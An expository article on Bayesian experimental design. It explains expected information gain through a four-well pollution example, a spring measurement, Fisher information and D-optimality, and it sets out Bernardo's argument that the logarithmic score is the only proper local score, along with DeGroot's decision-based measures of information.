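# Bayesian experimental design and expected information gain, from Lindley and Bernardo to deep adaptive design

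## What is expected information gain?

Bayesian experimental design is a statistical method for choosing which experiment to run. The experimenter writes down a probability model of the results each possible experiment might produce, uses it to score how useful those results should be on average, and runs the experiment with the best score. The choice may be the dose of a drug, the location of a sensor, the next question in a survey or the time to take a blood sample. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists applications in psychology, physics, bioinformatics, neuroscience and engineering. The usual score is expected information gain (EIG), which the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It measures how much an experiment should reduce the experimenter's uncertainty about an unknown quantity, averaged over all the results the experiment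 might produce.

### Four wells and one test

Suppose a town draws its water from four wells. Exactly one of them contains a pollutant, and each is equally likely to be the one. The town can pay for one laboratory test today. The laboratory can test water from a single well, or mix water from two wells and report whether the mixture contains the pollutant. The town has to decide which test to buy.

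The design, written ξ, is the part of an experiment that the experimenter controls, which here is the choice of wells that go into the sample. The outcome, y, is the experiment's result, here "positive" or "negative". Rainforth and colleagues treat the outcome as a random variable until the experiment has run, even when the process involves no chance, because the experimenter does not yet know the result. The target, θ, is the unknown quantity that the experimenter wants to learn about, here the identity of the bad well.

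The town's beliefs before the test form the prior distribution, p(θ), which gives each well a probability of 1/4. The likelihood, p(y|θ,ξ), is the probability of each outcome for a given target and design. If the laboratory mixes water from wells 1 and 2 and makes no errors, the likelihood of a positive result is 1 when the bad well is 1 or 2, and 0 otherwise. Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the marginal likelihood, p(y|ξ), which is the probability of an outcome when the target is unknown. For the mixed sample, the marginal likelihood of a positive result is 1/2.

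Once the result arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior distribution, which describes the town's beliefs after the test:

p(θ|y,ξ) = p(y|θ,ξ) p(θ) / p(y|ξ)

After a positive result on the mixture, wells 1 and 2 each have posterior probability 1/2, and wells 3 and 4 each have probability 0.

To say how much the town has learned, one needs a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, supplied the standard one in 1948. The entropy of a distribution is the average of the negative logarithm of its probabilities:

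H[p(θ)] = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ)

Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A uniform distribution over four wells has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and a distribution that puts all its probability on one well has an entropy of 0.

If the town tests a mixture of water from wells 1 and 2, either result leaves two equally likely wells, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 and the expected gain is 1 bit. If it tests well 1 alone, the result is positive with probability 1/4, and the town then knows the answer and has gained the full 2 bits. With probability 3/4 the result is negative, which leaves three equally likely wells and an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, a gain of only 0.415 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits. The town should test the mixture because its expected gain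 is higher, even though testing one well could gain more.

### Equivalent forms of the same quantity

The calculation just made follows the definition of expected information gain. It is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior, averaged over the outcomes that the marginal likelihood predicts:

EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E[ H[p(θ|y,ξ)] ]

The symbol E stands for an average. Writing both entropies out as averages of logarithms, over pairs of target and outcome that the model generates together, gives

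EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(θ|y,ξ) − log p(θ) ]

Bayes' rule says that the ratio of posterior to prior equals the ratio of likelihood to marginal likelihood. A positive test on well 1 alone shows this in numbers: the probability of well 1 rises from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4, and the likelihood of that result if well 1 is bad is 1 against a marginal likelihood of 1/4, again a factor of 4. Substituting one ratio for the other yields

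EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(y|θ,ξ) − log p(y|ξ) ] = H[p(y|ξ)] − E[ H[p(y|θ,ξ)] ]

This second form uses only the entropy of the outcome. It subtracts the uncertainty about the result that would remain if the target were known from the uncertainty before the test. For an error-free test the remaining uncertainty is zero, since anyone who knows the bad well knows what the laboratory will report. The gain is then the entropy of the result, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.811 bits for a result with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, the same values the first form gives.

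Multiplying the top and bottom of the likelihood ratio by p(θ) produces a third expression, which treats target and outcome alike:

EIG(ξ) = E[ log ( p(θ,y|ξ) / ( p(θ) p(y|ξ) ) ) ]

Information theorists call this the mutual information between the target and the outcome. It measures how far their joint distribution is from the one they would have if they were independent, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

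EIG can also be written in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The divergence of the posterior from the prior is the posterior average of log p(θ|y,ξ) − log p(θ). EIG is the average of this divergence over the possible outcomes, so it also measures how far the experimenter should expect the experiment to move their beliefs. The divergence is zero if the data leave the prior unchanged and positive otherwise, so EIG is never negative. A single surprising result can give a posterior with higher entropy than the prior, but the average posterior entropy over outcomes cannot be higher.

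The second form makes it easy to account for laboratory errors. Suppose the laboratory reports the wrong result 10% of the time, whether the true result is positive or negative. The outcome of a test on the mixture of wells 1 and 2 still has an entropy of 1 bit, because positive and negative reports remain equally likely. But even if we knew which well was bad, the report would have a 10% chance of being wrong, and so an entropy of 0.469 bits. The expected gain therefore falls to 0.531 bits. Calculating the gain from the posterior gives the same result. After a positive report, wells 1 and 2 each have a probability of 0.45 and wells 3 and 4 each have 0.05. This distribution has an entropy of 1.469 bits, which is 0.531 bits less than the prior entropy of 2 bits.

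If the town tossed a fair coin instead of testing the water, the outcome would be as hard to predict as the result of the best laboratory test, with an entropy of 1 bit. But knowing which well is bad would not help anyone predict the toss, so the whole bit of entropy would remain once the target was known, and the expected gain would be 0.

| Test | Entropy of the outcome (bits) | Entropy left once the target is known (bits) | EIG (bits) |
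|---|---|---|---|
| Two wells mixed, no errors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One well, no errors | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 |
| Two wells mixed, 10% errors | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| One well, 10% errors | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 |
| Fair coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An unpredictable outcome is therefore informative only to the extent that its unpredictability comes from uncertainty about the target. The table also shows that a perfect test on one well is more informative than a mixed test with 10% errors. The mixed test is better only when its error rate is below about 2.9%.

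The form of the outcome also limits the gain. A yes-or-no result has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so no such test can yield more than that, and the town needs at least two tests to be sure of finding the well. Two are enough if it tests a mixture of wells 1 and 2, then a mixture of wells 1 and 3, because the two results together identify the well. Each test contributes 1 bit. Testing single wells in turn gains 0.811 bits from the first test and an average of 0.689 from the second, for a total of 1.5. The statistician Morris DeGroot proves in *Changes in Utility as Information* that, in general, the expected information from two observations equals the expected information from the first plus the expected additional information from the second.

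These information gains depend on the target, which is the quantity the experimenter wants to learn about. Suppose that wells 1 and 2 lie north of the river, wells 3 and 4 lie south of it, and the town only wants to know which bank to close. Testing a mixture from wells 1 and 2 still yields 1 bit about that question. Testing a mixture from wells 1 and 3 yields nothing about the bank, though it is just as informative about the individual well. The target can be almost any unknown quantity. Besides model parameters, Rainforth and colleagues mention the highest point of a function, the output of an algorithm and predictions of future data. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) gives an example in which a simulated chemical spreads from an unknown source and drifts on a current. The best place for a single sensor to locate the source is about a fifth of the way across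 the area from its centre. The best place for predicting the later concentration at a particular spot is quite different and depends on the spot.

### Measurements on a continuous scale

Most laboratory instruments return a number, and the simplest model of such a measurement has an exact formula for EIG. Take a spring that stretches in proportion to its load. The experimenter hangs a weight x on it, reads the stretch y, and wants to learn θ, the stretch per unit of weight:

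y = θx + noise

The design is the weight x. The prior for θ is normal with variance τ², and the noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². For continuous quantities, entropy is defined with an integral instead of a sum. A normal distribution with variance v has an entropy of ½ ln(2πe v) nats, regardless of its mean.

Before the measurement, two things make the reading uncertain. Ignorance of θ contributes a variance of τ²x², and the noise contributes σ². If somebody revealed θ, only the noise would be left. The second form of EIG then gives

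EIG(x) = ½ ln(2πe(τ²x² + σ²)) − ½ ln(2πeσ²) = ½ ln(1 + τ²x²/σ²)

Starting from the target θ gives the same formula. The posterior for θ is also normal, with variance 1/(1/τ² + x²/σ²), and half the logarithm of the ratio of prior to posterior variance is the formula above. Cook (2008), in *How much do you expect to learn from that experiment?*, reports an expected gain of 0.58 for one observation with a prior variance of 2.19 and a noise variance of 1. The formula agrees with this, giving ½ ln 3.19 = 0.58 nats at x = 1.

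The fraction τ²x²/σ² is a signal-to-noise ratio. With no weight on the spring it is zero, and the reading contains only noise. If τ and σ both equal 1, a weight of 1 yields 0.35 nats, a weight of 2 yields 0.80, and a weight of 10 yields 2.31. Once the signal is much larger than the noise, each doubling of the weight adds only about 0.69 nats, which is one bit. For several readings, x² is replaced by the sum of the squared weights, so four readings with a weight of 1 give exactly as much information as one reading with a weight of 2. Since the formula rises with x without limit, the best design under this model always uses the heaviest weight available. Putting measurements at the ends of the range in this way causes trouble if the spring's response is not linear.

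In this example the noise is the same at every weight, and the design with the greatest EIG is also the one with the least predictable reading. Huan and colleagues point out that this holds whenever the noise is simply added to the signal and its distribution does not depend on the design or the target. The experimenter can then choose the design whose outcome has the highest entropy, a strategy called maximum entropy sampling. The shortcut can fail when the noise changes with the design. If the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the weight, so that σ = cx, the readings still become harder to predict as the weight increases, but the signal-to-noise ratio stays at τ²/c², and a heavier weight gives no more information than a light one. Maximum entropy sampling would still favor the heavy weight, just as it would favor tossing a coin over testing a single well, because it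 counts unpredictability that comes only from noise.

The entropy and divergence forms also behave differently for continuous quantities. The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. Recording the stretch per unit of weight in millimetres instead of centimetres adds ln 10 to the entropy of both the prior and the posterior, so the difference between them doesn't change. A nonlinear change of scale, such as replacing θ by its logarithm, can change the drop in entropy for an individual outcome, but not the average drop. Huan and colleagues attribute this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same value under any one-to-one relabelling of the target. An experimenter who works with stiffness will therefore rank experiments in the same order as one who works with stretch.

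For a single reading, the entropy drop and the divergence can differ considerably. In the spring example the posterior variance does not depend on y, so with τ, σ and x all equal to 1 the entropy falls by 0.35 nats whatever the reading. DeGroot's formula for the divergence between two normal distributions has an extra term for the distance between their means. If the reading is exactly what the experimenter predicted, the divergence is only 0.10 nats, because the posterior is narrower than the prior but has the same mean. If the reading is two standard deviations from the prediction, the divergence is 1.10 nats. Averaged over all possible readings, weighted by their probabilities, the divergence is 0.35 nats, the same as the entropy drop.

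### Fisher information and D-optimality

Statisticians were optimising experiments before anyone applied Shannon's entropy to them, and the older theory rests on a different quantity. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to a small change in the unknown parameter. In symbols it is the average of the squared slope of the log likelihood:

F(θ,ξ) = E[ (∂ log p(y|θ,ξ) / ∂θ)² ]

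The average is over outcomes, with θ held fixed. When F is large, neighbouring values of θ produce noticeably different data, so θ can be estimated precisely. In models like the spring, 1/F is the variance of the usual least-squares estimate. For the spring itself, F = x²/σ², which does not depend on θ, so the experimenter can work out the best weight without knowing θ.

In most models outside the linear family, the information an experiment provides depends on the parameters being estimated. Chaloner and Verdinelli's *Bayesian Experimental Design* discusses a laboratory at the University of Minnesota that tested the potency of batches of a drug on mice. The staff usually gave each of six equally spaced doses to ten mice and counted the survivors a week later. They wanted to find the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. Suppose that the chance of death rises with the dose d along an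 S-shaped logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(d − θ))), where θ is the LD50 and the steepness b is known. The Fisher information from one mouse is then b²p(1 − p). It is greatest at the LD50, where p is one half. A dose that kills 90% or 10% of the mice provides only 36% as much. The best experiment would therefore give every mouse the LD50, which is the unknown dose the experiment is meant to find.

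Practitioners have several ways around this circularity. The most common is to optimise the design as if a best guess for θ were true, which gives what statisticians call a locally optimal design. This is still everyday practice, and *cvxoptdes* (Chau, Segers and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that computes such designs for nonlinear models in industrial experiments. However, a design that is excellent at the guess may be poor at the true value, and the method ignores the experimenter's uncertainty about θ. A more cautious experimenter can choose the design with the best worst-case performance over θ, which Huan and colleagues describe as a difficult optimisation problem in general. Another option is to average the Fisher criterion over a prior. Rainforth and colleagues argue that anyone who does this has already specified a prior and a likelihood, and therefore a complete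 Bayesian model. EIG uses the same prior and likelihood and averages over θ from the start. In the mouse experiment, the laboratory had 54 earlier studies of the same drug, and Chaloner and Verdinelli suggest using the 54 LD50 estimates to build the prior for the next study.

When there are several unknowns, the Fisher information is a matrix with a row and a column for each, and the experimenter has to reduce it to one number before ranking designs. The best-known criterion, D-optimality, selects the design whose information matrix has the largest determinant. Equivalently, as Chau and colleagues note, a D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of parameter values that remain plausible after the data are observed.

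In linear models with normal noise and a normal prior, EIG and D-optimality meet. Write Γ for the prior covariance matrix, which generalises the variance τ² to several unknowns. The posterior covariance is (F + Γ⁻¹)⁻¹, and it does not depend on the data. The expected information gain is

EIG(ξ) = ½ ln det Γ − ½ ln det (F + Γ⁻¹)⁻¹

The first term does not depend on the design, so maximising EIG means minimising the determinant of the posterior covariance. This criterion is Bayesian D-optimality, which adds the prior precision Γ⁻¹ to the information from the data, F. If the prior is so vague that Γ⁻¹ is negligible next to F, the Bayesian and classical criteria select the same design.

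A straight line with unknown intercept and slope shows where EIG and D-optimality agree and where they differ. Let y = a + bx + noise, where x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let a, b and the noise all have variance 1. With two readings, the determinant of the classical information matrix is the squared distance between the two values of x, so D-optimality places one reading at each end. EIG is also highest for that design, at ½ ln 9, or 1.10 nats, compared with ½ ln 5, or 0.80 nats, for two readings at the same end. With a single reading, the determinant is zero for every x because one point cannot determine a line, so D-optimality cannot rank the designs. EIG still can, because it equals ½ ln(2 + x²), which is 0.35 nats in the middle of the range and 0.55 at either end. Huan and colleagues note that the Bayesian criteria remain usable in general when there are fewer observations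 than unknowns, because the prior supplies information that the data do not.

The agreement between EIG and D-optimality in linear models is reassuring, but it does not show that entropy is the only suitable measure. Chaloner and Verdinelli derive the same designs from a utility function with no logarithm, which Bruno de Finetti introduced in 1962. The equivalence does not hold beyond linear models, where the information matrix F varies with θ, the posterior need not be normal, and formulas that combine F with a prior are at best approximations to EIG.

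### From Lindley to the present

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's measure of information to experiments whose purpose was "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Much of the statistical theory of the time, following Abraham Wald, instead judged a procedure by the decisions it led to. Lindley measured knowledge using a prior distribution over the unknown parameter, and also examined when one experiment is more informative than another for every prior.

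Lindley contrasts the new measure with a stricter answer to that last question, due to the American statistician David Blackwell. In Blackwell's sense, one experiment is at least as informative as a second if adding random noise to the first's result can reproduce the second's. By this standard, the error-free test on two mixed wells beats the same test with 10% errors, because a random number generator can add those errors to a perfect result. But the standard can't rank mixing two wells against testing one, because neither result can be reproduced from the other. EIG ranks every pair of experiments, but the ranking depends on the choice of entropy as the measure of uncertainty.

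DeGroot generalised the idea in 1962 by allowing any concave function of the experimenter's beliefs to measure uncertainty. Concavity means that blending two states of belief never produces less uncertainty than they have on average. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that one experiment ranks above another in Blackwell's sense exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much for every such function. Entropy is one such function, and the probability of naming the wrong well when forced to guess is another. That probability is 3/4 before any test and falls to 1/2 on average after an error-free test, whether the town mixes two wells or samples one. The two tests therefore tie by this measure, although the mixture is better by entropy. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, wrote that there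 was still no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure of information.

The most influential argument for entropy came from José Bernardo (1979), who connected Lindley's goal of gaining knowledge to decision theory. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* showed that EIG is the expected utility of a scientist whose task is to report a probability distribution. In a 1995 review, Chaloner and Verdinelli described the whole subject, including the classical criteria, as maximising expected utility under different utility functions. But apart from one 1993 publication, they knew of no true case study in which anyone had formally applied Bayesian ideas to the design of a scientific experiment before running it.

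Computation was a large part of the obstacle. The wells and the spring have exact answers, but in most realistic models the marginal likelihood has no formula, and the experimenter must approximate it separately for every possible outcome. Rainforth and colleagues reviewed the methods, many of them borrowed from machine learning, that have since made such calculations practical. They attribute the modest use of Bayesian design up to then partly to the computation required and partly to a lack of expertise in fields that might use it, late regulatory guidance and old disputes over Bayesian statistics. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, issued its guidance on adaptive clinical trials, in which early results guide the later stages, only in 2019.

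## Why should information count as utility?

Decision theory has a rule for choosing experiments that does not involve information. The experimenter lists the actions available after the result, assigns a utility to each action under each possible truth, and runs the experiment with the highest expected utility. The town with four wells could follow this rule if it could put figures on the harm of closing a clean well and of leaving the polluted one in use. Many experimenters have no such figures. A physicist who measures the mass of a particle can't say what other people will do with the number, let alone how useful an extra decimal place would be.

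Bayesian decision theory requires a utility function, but Bernardo observed in 1979 that a scientist typically has no "clear idea of the utility of his results". Maximising expected information, as Lindley had proposed, avoids this difficulty. Bernardo argued that it is also consistent with the theory, because a scientist who maximises expected information is maximising expected utility in one particular decision problem, deciding what to report.

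### Reporting a belief

In Bernardo's set-up, the experimenter chooses a design, observes the outcome y, and then announces a probability distribution q over the target. The reward, u(q,θ), depends on q and on the target's true value θ. Statisticians call such a reward a scoring rule, and they also use scoring rules to judge probability forecasts, such as weather forecasts. The reward can be hypothetical, and nobody needs to learn the true value, because the experimenter uses the model to calculate how much reward to expect from each possible experiment and picks the one with the highest expected reward.

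Bernardo then requires the reward to be strictly proper, which means that announcing one's actual belief gives a higher expected reward than any other announcement. Many natural rules fail this condition. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, discuss one that amounts to rewarding forecasters with the probability they announced for the hypothesis that turns out to be true. Suppose a forecaster gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An honest report gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, but a report of complete certainty in the likelier hypothesis gets 0.8, so the rule encourages exaggeration. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the announced probability, an honest report gets −0.72 bits on average, a report of 0.9 and 0.1 gets −0.79, and a report of certainty risks a reward of minus infinity.

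The reward must also be local: it may depend on the report only through q(θ), the probability announced for the true value. If well 1 is the bad one, only the probability announced for well 1 counts, and it makes no difference how the report divided the rest among wells 2, 3 and 4. Finally, the reward must vary smoothly with the announced probability. Bernardo showed that these conditions leave a single family of rewards:

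u(q,θ) = A log q(θ) + B(θ)

Here A is a positive constant and B is any function of the true value.

### Why only the logarithm fits

When the target has a finite number of possible values, the proof takes a few lines. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the experimenter's beliefs after seeing the data, all of them above zero, and let a report of q₁, …, qₙ earn uᵢ(qᵢ) if value i is true. Locality is what allows us to write uᵢ as a function of qᵢ alone. The experimenter wants to maximise

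Σ pᵢ uᵢ(qᵢ), subject to Σ qᵢ = 1

A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the constraint. Subtract λ(Σ qᵢ − 1) from the expected reward, set the derivative with respect to each qᵢ to zero, and the result is pᵢ uᵢ′(qᵢ) = λ. Because the reward is proper, the maximum lies at q = p, and so

pᵢ uᵢ′(pᵢ) = λ for every i

At this stage λ could still depend on the beliefs. But the equation holds for every i, so p₁u₁′(p₁) = p₂u₂′(p₂). Now keep p₁ fixed and vary p₂, letting the probability of a third value absorb the difference. The left side does not change, so the right side can't change either, and p₂u₂′(p₂) must be the same number for every p₂ between 0 and 1 − p₁. Since p₁ can be as small as we like, this covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The same reasoning applies to every pair of values, so all the products equal one constant, A. That gives uᵢ′(p) = A/p, and integrating gives

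uᵢ(q) = A log q + Bᵢ

A has to be positive, since otherwise the honest report would earn the least instead of the most.

The value of an experiment follows directly. An experimenter with beliefs p who reports them honestly expects to earn Σ pᵢ(A log pᵢ + Bᵢ), which is −A H[p] + Σ pᵢBᵢ. Take this quantity after the experiment, average it over the possible outcomes, and subtract its value before the experiment. The entropy terms give A times the expected drop in entropy. The B terms cancel because the posterior, averaged over outcomes, equals the prior. In the town's case, the two possible posteriors after testing the mixture of wells 1 and 2 are (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½), and their average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). What remains is

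expected gain in reward = A × EIG(ξ)

The constant A only sets the unit, such as bits or nats. B(θ) is how much the experimenter likes or dislikes each possible truth. The town might hope that the bad well is number 3 because it is the cheapest to replace, but no test can change which well is bad, so that hope should not affect which test the town buys. Experimenters can therefore use log q(θ) as the reward without specifying anything else. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) builds on this formulation by defining the value of an experiment as the improvement in the best attainable score. It obtains EIG by choosing the logarithmic score.

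The proof needs at least three possible values, so that p₂ can vary while p₁ is fixed. With only two, p₂ is always 1 − p₁, and the condition reduces to p u₁′(p) = (1 − p) u₂′(1 − p), which many functions satisfy. Locality also excludes no reward, because a report on two hypotheses is a single number and any reward depends only on the probability announced for the truth. Bernardo's argument therefore does not single out entropy for a yes-or-no target, such as whether a patient has a disease. Roche and Shogenji accept this and add only that an experimenter who uses another measure may run into difficulty if the question is later extended to three or more answers.

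Most of the mathematics was older than Bernardo's paper. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007) credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with proving in 1966 that, when there are more than two possible answers, no other proper score depends only on the probability of the correct one. According to DeGroot, Good also discussed the problem of reporting a distribution for a logarithmic reward in 1969. Bernardo's contribution was to apply the result to the choice of experiments. McCutcheon's *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (2019) proved that the smoothness condition is unnecessary.

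### Is locality reasonable?

Few people object to strict properness, so the case for EIG depends mainly on locality. The best-known score that is strictly proper but not local is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 in a paper on checking weather forecasts. Its reward form is 2q(θ) − Σ q², where the sum runs over every hypothesis in the report, including the false ones. An honest report scores Σ p², the sum of the squared probabilities, on average.

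The town could use this score to choose a test. Before any test, Σ p² is 0.25. An error-free test sorts equally likely hypotheses into groups. The truth lies in a group of k out of n hypotheses with probability k/n, and Σ p² is then 1/k, so each group adds 1/n to the average, whatever its size. The expected score is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of hypotheses. Any error-free test that splits the four wells into two groups has an expected score of 0.5, whether the split is 2 to 2 or 1 to 3.

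If the laboratory makes errors, the two criteria can disagree outright. Suppose it always reports a single well correctly but gets a mixture wrong 2% of the time. The posterior probabilities after a mixed test are then 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, in some order.

| Test | EIG (bits) | Expected sum of squared probabilities | Expected chance of naming the bad well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
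| Two wells mixed, no errors | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One well, no errors | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Two wells mixed, 2% errors | 0.859 | 0.480 | 0.490 |

The town should test the mixture despite the errors if it goes by EIG, but it should test one well if it goes by the quadratic score or the chance of naming the bad well. A bigger problem shows why these measures disagree. McCutcheon describes a game in which one player thinks of a number from 1 to 1024 and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. Halving the range each time takes ten questions. The quadratic score rates "is it above 512?" and "is it 1?" as equally good openings, each worth 2/1024, while their EIGs are 1 bit and about 0.011 bits. The quadratic score is right about the player's position after one question, since the chance of naming the number is 2/1024 either way. But halving leaves the player much closer to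 the answer, and entropy counts that progress. A player who used the quadratic score would have to plan several questions ahead to see it.

McCutcheon also gives two direct arguments for locality, one of them based on how Bayes' rule treats evidence. When data arrive, the rule favours whichever theory gave them the higher probability, regardless of the probabilities the theories gave to events that did not happen. A measure of accuracy should plausibly agree with this, and only a local one can.

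The other argument is a thought experiment. Someone tosses a coin and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die. Either may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of landing six and Beatrice thinks it has a one-half chance. Their probabilities for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The coin lands heads. The quadratic score rates Amy as less accurate, with a sum of squared errors of 0.14 compared with 0.135 for Beatrice, even though they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. A local score rates them equally because both gave heads a probability of 0.7.

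The quadratic score can even penalise a forecast for putting more probability on the truth. In Roche and Shogenji's example there are three hypotheses, of which the first is true. One forecast gives them probabilities of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31, and another gives 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55. The second forecast puts more probability on the truth but has the larger squared error, 0.665 against 0.577. Roche and Shogenji regard this as a fault in the score, though they concede that the second forecast is misleading because its likeliest hypothesis is false. Someone who will act on the likeliest hypothesis does better with the first forecast. Locality is therefore less persuasive as a condition for grading beliefs when those beliefs will guide a choice.

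Other objections concern the logarithm itself. The economist Reinhard Selten complained that under the logarithmic score it is an "unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something that then happens, and that the score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Shuford and colleagues had themselves asked how a teacher could give a student a mark of minus infinity. McCutcheon replies that infinity is a fair penalty for certainty in a falsehood, and that the penalty is only about 40 bits even for an event given a probability of one in a trillion. Unless the model is wrong, the problem is smaller still in experimental design, because experimenters average the score over their own beliefs. An outcome to which they give zero probability adds nothing to the average, and the expected penalty for n hypotheses never exceeds log n.

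A more serious limitation is that a local score ignores how far a wrong answer is from the truth. Roche and Shogenji illustrate this with the year of John F. Kennedy's death, 1963. Suppose someone moves from 70% confidence in 1961 to 70% confidence in 1962, with the probability of 1963 at 10% throughout. The new belief is closer to the truth, but it scores no better under either the logarithmic or the quadratic score, because both treat the years as labels with no order. This limitation comes with a convenient property of EIG, which is that relabelling the target leaves the ranking of experiments unchanged. An experimenter who cares about the size of an error, as an engineer estimating a load usually does, has a reason to reject Bernardo's locality premise.

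### Weaker forms of locality

When the target is continuous, locality can be relaxed by degrees, so that the reward depends on the slope or curvature of the reported density at the true value as well as its height. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, worked out which of these rewards are proper. Allowing the slope adds no new rules, but allowing the curvature as well adds many. In general, new rules appear whenever the highest derivative allowed is even and never when it is odd. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, developed a parallel theory for discrete targets, in which the reward may depend on the probabilities of the true value's neighbours.

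The simplest of the new rules for continuous targets is the Hyvärinen score, which combines the curvature of log q at the true value with half the square of the slope of log q there. Multiplying a density by a constant does not change the slope or curvature of its logarithm, so one can compute the score without the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Computing that constant is often the hardest part of a Bayesian calculation.

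Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie (2019), in *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations*, replaced the logarithm in Bernardo's decision problem with the Hyvärinen score. The best design then maximises the trace of the Fisher information matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries), averaged over the prior. This is much easier to compute than EIG and has the same decision-theoretic justification, apart from the weaker form of locality. But the designs can be poor. For two readings of the straight line with unknown intercept and slope, the trace is 2 + x₁² + x₂². This equals 4 whether the readings are at opposite ends or both at the same end, although two readings at the same end cannot separate the intercept from the slope.

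Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, shows that this is a general weakness. In one example, the experimenter measures the concentration of a substance in an organism at chosen times over 24 hours to learn two unknown rates that govern its uptake and excretion. The trace criterion places every measurement at hour 24, and measurements at a single time cannot separate the two rates. Overstall adds that this is harmless if the experimenter wants to maximise this criterion and will analyse the data with a proper prior, so the objection is to using the criterion as a default.

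The trace also depends on the units of the parameters. Recording one parameter in millimetres instead of centimetres divides its Fisher information by 100, which can change the choice of design. Prangle and colleagues repair both faults by adding an opponent to Bernardo's decision problem. After the experimenter has chosen a design, the opponent recombines the parameters to make that design look as bad as possible, within a limit on overall scale. The best design against this opponent maximises the determinant of the average Fisher information, a criterion related to D-optimality. If the score is logarithmic, the opponent makes no difference, and the designs that maximise EIG remain the best. Strict locality therefore protects against arbitrary choices of parameter, while the weaker version has to get that protection in another way.

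### Any decision defines a measure of information

DeGroot approached the matter from the opposite direction. Instead of asking which reward suits a scientist with no particular decision in view, DeGroot began with an arbitrary decision problem and defined information by it. Let U(θ,d) be the utility of decision d when the target has the value θ. A person with beliefs p can expect at best

V(p) = max over d of Σ p(θ) U(θ,d)

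The expected information in an experiment is the average of V over the possible posteriors, minus V at the prior. It is never negative because V is convex. V is convex because someone who learns which of two beliefs the evidence supports can choose a decision to suit that belief, instead of choosing one decision for a blend of both. The convexity of V also makes −V one of DeGroot's concave measures of uncertainty.

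Different decisions give different measures of information. If the task is to estimate a number with a squared-error penalty, the best estimate is the mean, V is minus the variance, and information is the expected reduction in variance. If the task is to name the true hypothesis, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, V is the highest probability in the distribution, shown in the last column of the table above. In Bernardo's task, which is to announce a distribution for a logarithmic reward, V is minus the entropy and the expected information is EIG.

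Conversely, DeGroot notes that every suitably regular convex function V arises from some decision problem. A statistician who adopts a measure of uncertainty for its mathematical elegance has therefore still chosen a utility function. So Bernardo's difficulty has no neutral solution, because choosing entropy, variance or any other measure commits the experimenter to valuing some reports or actions above others.

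Parry and colleagues describe how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper scoring rule. A person reports a distribution, we take the action that would be best if that distribution were correct, and the score is the resulting loss. Nobody can expect to gain by misreporting, since by their own beliefs it cannot lead to a better action. *Action-BED* (2026) applies the same construction to planning experiments and notes that the score need not be strictly proper, because several reports may lead to the same action. If the town will close whichever well it thinks most likely, reports of 0.4 and 0.5 for that well have the same effect. Properness alone is therefore compatible with nearly every purpose an experimenter might have, and in Bernardo's argument locality narrows the choice to one.

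When the utilities are known, DeGroot's quantity is what Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer called the expected value of sample information in their standard 1961 work on statistical decisions. If the utilities are in money and the person is indifferent to risk, it is the most that person should pay for the data.

### Results that raise uncertainty

An experiment can leave the experimenter less certain than before. Suppose 5% of a population has a disease, and a screening test detects every case but also comes back positive for an equal number of healthy people. For someone who tests positive, the probability of disease rises from 5% to 50%, and the entropy rises from 0.286 bits to 1 bit. If information is the drop in entropy, a positive result provides −0.714 bits.

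DeGroot rejects this conclusion. A result that spreads out the distribution is as informative as one that concentrates it, because it reveals that the earlier belief was probably misplaced. The mistake lies in comparing the experimenter's expected utility now with the expected utility before, when the earlier figure rested on a belief that the data have since corrected. The right comparison uses the new belief for both sides. It sets the best decision now against the decision that the person would have taken without the result:

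I(y) = V(posterior) − [expected utility, under the posterior, of the decision that was best under the prior]

This is never negative, because under the new belief the new best decision is at least as good as the old one.

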